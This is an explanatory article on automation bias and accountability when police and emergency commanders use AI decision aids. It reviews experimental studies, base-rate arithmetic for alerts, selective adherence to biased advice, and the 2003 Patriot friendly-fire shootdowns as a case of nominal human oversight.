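# Automation bias and accountability when police and emergency commanders decide with AI

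## Command decisions, decision aids and the human check

A command decision is a decision by someone in charge of a public security operation about where to send people, whom to stop or protect, or what to restrict. Examples include an inspector allocating the night's patrols, a dispatcher sending a car to a reported shooting, and police setting the level of protection for a victim of domestic violence, arresting a suspect based on an identification, or keeping one club's supporters away from a football match. Software now supplies part of the information for these decisions, as risk scores, sensor alerts, matches from a face database or written summaries.

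Laws and official policies commonly address the risk of software error by requiring a human to decide. This protects people only if the human can notice that the software is wrong and acts on it. Oversight is real if the human check can detect and stop a system's errors and does so at a useful rate in practice, and nominal if the check exists in the procedure but rarely changes a wrong outcome. The two look much the same on paper because both leave an officer's name in the file.

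### Control rooms and commanders

Many command decisions start in a control room, where a police force takes calls and sends out officers. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, sets out the steps in its *Responding to the Public Policy*, in force since February 2026. A contact handler listens to the caller, assesses the danger with a checklist called THRIVE (threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability, engagement), and then grades the incident. Officers should reach an emergency within 15 minutes and a priority incident within an hour. Lower grades lead to a visit within 24 hours, an appointment, or a resolution by phone. To meet the 15-minute limit, dispatchers must assign a unit within four minutes, and their target is two and a half. A handler who is unsure of the grade should ask a supervisor, unless asking would delay an urgent response.

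The grade and the assessment behind it go into the incident log, and staff must repeat the assessment when new information changes the risk. If nobody has attended a priority incident, dispatch staff review it after one hour, a supervisor after two and the force duty manager after four. The force already uses an AI-assisted call handler, Andi-Esra, in this process for non-emergency contact.

Checks of this kind can fail with no AI involved. In July 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales rated Staffordshire Police's response to the public inadequate for the second consecutive inspection. Police Professional's *Staffordshire Police 999 response rated inadequate again* (2026) reported that inspectors found staff frequently downgraded priority incidents without an adequate risk assessment or a supervisor's sign-off. When a check fails in a case that involves software, the software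 did not necessarily cause the failure.

British police use three command roles for larger incidents and planned events. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines these roles in *Command structure* (2026). The gold commander sets the strategy and any limits on tactics. The silver commander runs the tactical response within those limits. Each bronze commander controls officers in one area or on one task, such as a cordon. The roles do not follow rank. According to the College's *Command structures* (2013), a senior officer who is present does not take over simply by being senior, and gold "should not make tactical decisions". Until these roles are filled, a force incident manager holds command. The College's *Initial response* requires that manager to document every decision and the reasons for it.

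This arrangement spreads one decision over several people. A silver commander often has not heard the call or seen the camera footage, and works from someone else's account. If software produced that account, the commander may not know it, and may have no quick way to check the original call or footage.

### What the software hands over

A decision aid is software that gives a human a score, alert, match, ranking or text to use in a decision. The form of the output largely determines what a person must do to find a mistake in it.

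| Output | Example | How a person could find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Risk that a violent partner will attack again | Talk to the victim and look for facts that the score leaves out |
| Alert | A sensor reports a gunshot or a weapon | Play the recording, look at the image, or go to the place |
| Match | A face on camera resembles one in a database | Find evidence other than resemblance, such as where the person was |
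| Ranking | Streets in order of predicted crime | Compare the list over weeks with crimes that the public reports |
| Generated text | A summary of intelligence about an event | Open the source behind each claim |

People can also check a system at different stages. Some officers approve each output before anyone acts on it, as a detective does with a face match. This gives them a chance to catch every error, but it can mean hundreds of routine approvals. Other people monitor a system that acts by itself and step in when it goes wrong, so they have to stay attentive even though it mostly works. A manager may instead review totals, such as a month's false alarms. This review comes too late for anyone an error has already harmed, but it can expose a pattern that no single officer would see, such as a sensor that performs badly in one district.

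### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output and discount contrary information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when an officer arrests a man who has an alibi because the software matched him. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when no warning appears on the screen and a call taker treats a dangerous call as routine.

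The classic experiment on both errors, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the right button. There were 100 such events. Half the students had the aid, which monitored the instruments, announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong one on six others.

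Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, about 65%, although the correct reading was on their screen. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. But the aid itself was right on 88 events. The students' averages imply that they corrected between five and six of its twelve failures and mishandled about five of the events on which it was right. The human check therefore added less than one correct response per 100 events to what the aid would have achieved alone, even though the students had perfect instruments to check against. Whether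 that is acceptable depends on how much harm the failures do. A five-point gain across routine events is worth having in most jobs, but it hardly makes up for an armed raid on the wrong house.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its directives were correct when the real figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that the errors came less from their opinion of the aid than from their view of who was responsible for checking. In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs were no better at catching the events that the aid had missed.

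Undergraduates with nothing at stake are weak evidence about trained professionals, but pilots did no better in a related trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An officer's sincere statement that "I would always check" is therefore poor evidence of what the officer does. Results from more recent experiments, some with police officers and civil servants, are more mixed on how common the bias is.

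### The hardest task with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published sixteen years before the flight experiment, explained why monitoring a good machine is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about operators in process industries such as chemical plants. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mainly rare and abnormal situations, which demand the most skill. But the operator no longer does the ordinary work through which people acquire and keep that skill. A formerly experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be inexperienced, and has to take over when something is already wrong.

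Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a source for only about half an hour when little was happening on it. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Those who controlled a process manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone monitoring an automated process who must act suddenly has only minimal information. An organisation also installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then gives the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

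Her argument fits some decision aids better than others. An officer who still interviews victims every day keeps the skill needed to question a risk score. An analyst who now reads summaries instead of raw intelligence may lose that skill, and new analysts may never develop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence of such a loss outside policing. It cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of hands-on control and practice on simulators. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job.

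### Rejecting advice, and choosing which advice to follow

People also err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that automation bias harms decisions through too much compliance with such advice, and algorithm aversion through too little. Which tendency dominates depends on the type of task and the level of automation.

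Selective adherence, which means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, is harder to spot. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* examines cases where that belief is a stereotype. An officer with this habit would accept a high risk score for a man from a distrusted neighbourhood and overrule the same score for a man from a respectable one. The officer's override rate, the share of the system's outputs that the human changes or rejects, could look healthy even though the overrides would add the officer's prejudice to any errors the software makes.

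### Why most alerts can be false

How much scepticism an alert deserves depends on the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. For rare events, this share can be very low even when the system classifies most cases correctly.

In an invented example, a scanner at a railway station checks 10,000 passengers, 10 of whom carry a knife. It detects 90% of the knives and wrongly flags 1% of the passengers who have none. It therefore raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged passengers who carry a knife, is 9 divided by 109, or about 8%, even though it classifies 99% of all passengers correctly.

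The formula makes the cause visible. If *p* is the share of people who carry a knife, *s* the share of knives detected and *f* the share of other people wrongly flagged, then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If 1,000 of the 10,000 passengers carried knives, the same scanner would produce 900 correct alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 91%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how common the event is where officers will use the system.

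With an 8% value, an officer at the barrier who treats every alert as a knife will confront a hundred innocent people. After a few days of false alarms, the officer may begin to wave everyone through, which is the right call for eleven in twelve alerts but lets nine knives onto the trains. A quick second look, say at the scanner image, can avoid both problems if the image distinguishes a knife from an umbrella. The tenth knife, which the scanner missed, is a possible error of omission and will not show up in any figure about alerts.

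Override rates also have to be read against the share of alerts that are correct. An officer who rejects 5% of alerts may be checking carefully if 95% are correct. At this station, where far fewer are correct, the same rate would mean that the human check had almost stopped working.

### Five conditions for real oversight

The research on automation bias and the arithmetic of rare events together suggest five conditions for a human check that works:

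1. The person has information about the case that does not come from the system.
2. The person has enough time to use it.
3. The person is competent, both at the task and in knowing how the system tends to fail.
4. The person has authority to refuse the output without penalty.
5. Records show whether errors were caught.

These practical tests are separate from the legal definitions of oversight. A second officer who reads the same summary adds no independent information. Having independent information is clearly not enough, though, since Skitka's students had it on the same screen and ignored it most of the time. It also has to be easy to reach. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra effort.

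Officials who lack the time to check a decision tend to lack the competence as well. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner and colleagues on officials who "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack the "time, context or skills" to make an adequate one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may also increase reliance on the software. Checks are therefore likely to be weakest in the emergencies where an error does most damage. A commander with four minutes may have plenty of time to replay a recording, but hardly enough to trace the sources of an intelligence report.

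An officer's authority to overrule the software depends on incentives as much as formal powers. An officer who follows a wrong score can point to the score, while one who overrules a correct score has to answer for it alone, so agreeing is the safe choice whatever the evidence. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, so accountability can help. But it has to cover careless agreement as well as mistaken refusal, or it will push officers towards following the software.

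Of the five, only records let an outsider see whether the other four made any difference. A signature or a ticked box is not enough, since Bainbridge observed that people who must keep a log "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A useful record includes the system's output, the human's decision, the reason for it, and what turned out to be true. Even the recorded outcome can mislead when officers look for crime on a system's advice. Discovered incidents, which officers find because they were sent to a place, will tend to confirm the prediction that sent them there. Reported incidents, which come from the public, offer a more independent test. If discovered incidents also go back into the system's data, they create a feedback loop, in which outputs steer action, the action produces data, and the data shape later outputs.

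It is disputed whether meeting such conditions would be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight is unlikely to protect people even where officials have real discretion, because they typically misjudge when to depart from the software. According to the paper, American judges regularly deviate from algorithmic advice, usually for the worse. If that holds generally, letting officials reject the software's advice may only replace its errors with human ones. The objection is strongest where officials never learn how their overrides turned out. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether that person would have come back to court. An officer sent to a gunshot alert can at least find out within minutes whether there is any sign of a shooting.

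## Experiments with police officers, civil servants and army cadets

The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed about two thirds of the wrong prompts. Experiments with people closer to public security work have mostly found less deference to the machine. They have also found that people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. However, these experiments used written scenarios or short picture tasks, and some could not measure whether anyone caught an error.

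### Dutch officers and the escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock system that resembled one the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each scenario, the officer had to help close off the area and choose between two locations on a map. The system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the locations. The officers completed 294 scenarios in all.

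The researchers interviewed officers to learn what police intuition would suggest, then randomly varied whether the recommendation matched it. Officers told them, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always flee by highway in fast cars, so the location near the highway was the intuitive choice. The researchers also varied whether the system gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by highway. The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

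| Recommendation | Mean trust without an explanation | Mean trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers' trust in a recommendation was 0.38 points higher when it agreed with their intuition (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 with each extra point of trust, although the confidence interval for this link nearly included no effect.

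Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their results support a weaker claim. Officers rated their trust in advice at nearly 5 out of 7 even when it went against their intuition. By the study's estimates, the extra trust they placed in advice that matched their intuition would raise the odds of following it by only about 10%, though they may also have preferred the intuitive location for other reasons.

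The experiment also did not designate either location as correct, so an officer who refused the counterintuitive one may have avoided a mistake or may have let the robber escape. It measured how officers weigh a machine's advice against their own experience, not how often they catch its errors.

### Teachers' contracts and the benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants in the Netherlands made decisions about the employment of school teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm group did not follow the prediction more often in either the first study, with 605 participants, or the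 second, with 904.

This finding is narrower than "no automation bias" suggests, because the comparison would also have shown no difference if both groups had followed a bad prediction far too often. Skitka compared people with an aid to people without one, which is the relevant comparison for a police force deciding whether to introduce a tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's comparison matters more to a force that wants to replace a human analyst's advice with software.

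The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the human expert's.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no sign of automation bias in a third study, with 1,345 civil servants. This time they found no selective adherence either, and the pattern ran in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the study's timing, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the advice of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal had probably made the civil servants alert to the risks of such advice.

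The explanation is plausible, but the third study differed in both its participants and its timing, so it cannot separate their effects. Civil servants may differ from the earlier participants, or they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal did cause the change, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used an aircraft task with right and wrong answers to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, from which the researchers selected people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

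Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the image obscured. After their first answer, they usually received advice and could change their mind. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either having completed extensive testing and training or still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

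The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The text of the paper gives rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%. By either measure, the cadets switched a little more than half as often. They switched in 8.5% of rounds after advice from a fully tested source and in 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public sample did not respond to either distinction.

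To see which way people switched, the researchers looked at the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

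The percentages for wrong switches look low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, a statistical model predicts error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is doubtful because they seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, although they write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received advice that agreed would count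 as having rejected correct advice, despite having no reason to switch. The rates of automation bias would also be too low, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to a wrong one.

The cadets' advantage in the wrong-advice rounds is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but accept that they cannot prove it. The public sample may have followed advice more because its members were close to guessing, as they scored 52% in practice on a task where guessing gives 50%. Yet the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the case that exposure to AI explains the gap. The groups also differed in nationality, the year they were tested and whether they had chosen a military career.

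Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in the earlier survey of 9,000 people followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Brief training in AI might therefore make officers more trusting before further experience makes them more careful.

### Why the flight simulator gave worse results

Other recent experiments also report modest effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites one in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. In another, people who received advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm. Skitka's students probably did so much worse with wrong advice for several reasons, most of which make the newer results less reassuring for a control room.

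Experience with the aid may matter most. Skitka's students used an aid that was nearly always right and could learn to depend on it. The aircraft advice was right or wrong at random, and the Dutch officers saw at most three recommendations. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more errors of this kind when an aid is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of reliable systems. Officers who distrust a new tool may come to depend on it after a year of good advice.

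The students also had several tasks at once, whereas an officer reading about a stabbing in an online survey has only that scenario to consider. Kahn and colleagues limited their cadets' time but gave them no second task. Time pressure alone may not increase the number of errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Correct advice led the experts to fix a wrong judgement 29 times, so advice that changed their conclusions more often made them wrong than right.

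The pathologists and the cadets gave their own answers before they saw any advice, while Skitka's students received the prompt as the event happened. Committing to an answer first may protect people against bad advice, but this is a guess because these experiments did not compare the two sequences. A police force could use the same approach by requiring officers to record an assessment before the software displays its score.

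None of the newer experiments tested errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system is silent. Such errors can occur only if the system is sometimes silent and the person can still act, and no experiment combined these two conditions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious for alert systems because they are silent most of the time.

Higher stakes could affect behaviour either way, because an officer on duty has more reason to check a score than a survey participant does, but also more to lose by overruling one that turns out to be right. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, and police officers may want to appear independent of a machine. Choices in a written scenario may be closer to what the pilots in the false fire trial wrote in their questionnaire than to what they did in the cockpit. Trials in working control rooms,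 such as one with emergency calls in Copenhagen, are better evidence, but few exist.

Responsibility mattered in Skitka's results, and an experiment planned for 2026 is meant to find out whether people feel less responsible for a decision once an AI risk score seems to have settled it. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) describes the experiment, a master's project at Brunel University that gives law enforcement and intelligence staff an ambiguous terrorism case, with or without a score.

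### Explanations as a remedy

The single-sentence reasons given in the escape route experiment had no measurable effect on trust, and more trust would have been an improvement only if it went to the better recommendations. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help, because officers who can see why the system chose a location should be able to tell a good reason from a bad one.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested fuller explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay participants. In each of eight rounds, participants had three minutes to choose a crime hotspot for a patrol. They read notes that stood in for an officer's diary and tips from colleagues, made a choice, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The explanations gave the main factors and their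 weights, a confidence score and a similar past case. They appeared as text, graphics or both, and a comparison group saw no explanation.

No form of explanation made participants better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The retired officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds on average, and the lay participants in three. The researchers had set up the rounds so that the AI was right in four and the notes in five. The lay participants would therefore have done better by always following either the AI or the notes than they did by weighing one against the other.

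Officers who saw text and graphics together rated their trust in the AI at about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 in the other groups, but their decisions were no better. With only 12 officers spread over four groups, the difference in trust could easily be chance, and it did not appear among the lay participants. The written comments are more informative. Half the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning first and looked at the AI's recommendation afterwards. Twelve lay participants wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

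Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that explanations may give people a false sense of understanding. An explanation also comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it adds no independent evidence. Robbers often flee by highway, but that does not tell an officer where this robber went. A witness who saw the car turn towards the town would be far more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted users to verify the output independently.

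### When errors match prejudice

Following advice that fits one's experience is sensible when the experience is sound. An officer who knows how robbers escape should question a system that sends the patrol elsewhere. But when the officer's belief is a stereotype, the same habit leads the officer to accept wrong advice that agrees with it.

Suppose an officer catches a share *q* of the system's errors that fit the officer's prejudice and a larger share *r* of the others. If a share *m* of all errors fits the prejudice, then

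share of errors caught = *mq* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

In an invented example, an officer catches 10% of the errors that fit the officer's prejudice (*q*) and 80% of those that don't (*r*). The officer then catches 45% of all errors if half of them fit the prejudice, but only 17% if 90% do. Selten and colleagues consider this especially worrying because AI systems tend to reproduce the biases in past human decisions. An officer who shares those biases will be worst at catching the errors that the system makes most often.

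The selective officer still lets fewer errors through than someone who trusts the software blindly and catches none, but the remaining errors fall mostly on people from distrusted neighbourhoods. If a system flags 20 innocent people, ten from a distrusted neighbourhood and ten from a respectable one, an officer who follows every flag stops all 20. The selective officer, with the same catch rates as before, stops nine people from the first neighbourhood and two from the second. The human check made the outcome discriminatory, although the software's mistakes were evenly split. The file shows nine overrides out of 20 flags, which looks like diligent oversight.

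Selective adherence is also harder to repair. Better software improves the decisions of people who follow all its advice, but people who follow only what they agree with may reject the improved advice where it corrects them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found something like this among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who received advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias by nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), describing the same project, reported that participants largely ignored the advice, and did so in line with their own preferences, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable.

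Court records show signs of the same problem. *Man and machine* cites research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when American judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The departures were associated with longer sentences for black defendants. Prejudice is one possible explanation, but judges may also have known relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. To detect selective adherence in its own records, a police force should therefore compare override rates for people with the same score from different neighbourhoods or ethnic groups, and then check which overrides turned out to be right.

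## Air defence crews and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The West Point cadets identified aircraft in pictures. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American soldiers operating the Patriot air defence system had to make similar judgements about real aircraft, and they shot down two from their own side: a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

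Air defence differs greatly from police work, but the Patriot shootdowns are a useful comparison because humans supervised the system, the first crew had only about a minute to decide, and official inquiries later examined the chain of events. Their findings range from the software's criteria to missing radio equipment.

### A setting from a different kind of war

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where the crew watches symbols that represent detected objects. Software classifies each object, for example as an aircraft or a missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

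John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The software for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. Early studies suggested that the software handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army advised against using automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984.

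Ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army was very confident in the system after that war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper. By his account, a specialist who investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

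### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The aircraft carried IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which answers a radio challenge with a code marking the aircraft as friendly. Ground staff had found it working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the equipment had developed a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

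As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

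The IFF challenge added little independent evidence, because the software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile. The same missing reply therefore supported both the classification and the crew's confidence in it, though a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also fail to reply. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might also have prevented the Tornado from replying on Mode 1.

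The crew also knew little about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was faulty if they had known more about the surrounding airspace.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the system was likely to reclassify the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. Firing early is reasonable when the threat is real, because a crew that waits too long may die. Tighter classification criteria would have kept a descending Tornado from appearing as a missile, so the crew would not have had to choose between firing and waiting.

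### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to his aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was the target. These reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Hawley's account differs on three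 points.

| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the operators saw | The F/A-18, which they took for a missile | A false missile track that came from electromagnetic interference |
| The order | Launch two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
| Discipline | No action | An Army board recommended a reprimand |

In Hawley's version, the tactical director at the command centre meant only to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure. The interceptor then used its seeker to look for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found White's jet instead.

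Hawley wrote fourteen years later and cites no document for the order, but he led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. His version also explains how a jet could look like a much faster missile, which the official summary did not, as the *Post* noted. The accounts of the order may be compatible, because someone writing a short summary could easily describe an instruction that caused a launch as an order to launch. Commanders may also have declined to issue the reprimand that the board recommended.

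If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because the person operating it misunderstood what his order would do. The second battery's report may also have been weak confirmation, since the same interference could have misled both batteries.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

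Hawley counts two mistaken shootdowns among only 11 engagements, or 18%. The rate per flight was far lower, roughly one in 20,000 across 41,000 flights. As with the knife scanner, real threats were so rare that even a low error rate made mistakes a large share of the engagements.

The system's alerts were probably less reliable than this, because the 11 engagements include only cases in which a battery fired. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described operators sometimes seeing incoming missiles that did not exist. Crews may have correctly ignored many of these false alerts. The published accounts give no count, and the task force's full report is classified, so the crews' override rate is unknown.

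The task force identified three weaknesses. First, the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The task force thought this design suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

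In a third incident, on 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked its radar on his aircraft and that he assumed the radar was hostile. Like the Patriot crews, he acted on a warning without knowing whom he was firing at.

### Why the human in the loop was a weak safeguard

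The human check on Patriot was little more than nominal when judged by the five conditions for real oversight. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information from outside the system. They had a minute, which was enough time to hold fire but not to work out what else was flying nearby. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same difficulty among process operators.

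The RAF board described this Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had prepared them for the wrong task. The Army's board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Officials' rules required "positive human control" but never clearly defined it, and he writes that officials could claim it when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

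The crews had authority to hold fire, but this did little good when their training and the command climate pushed them towards firing. Investigators could reconstruct events in detail from the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements. Earlier evidence had been available from the near misses of 1991, the IFF failures in exercises and similar incidents in operational tests, but the Army had not corrected the problems. Recording errors is therefore not enough unless someone with the power to change the system acts on the record.

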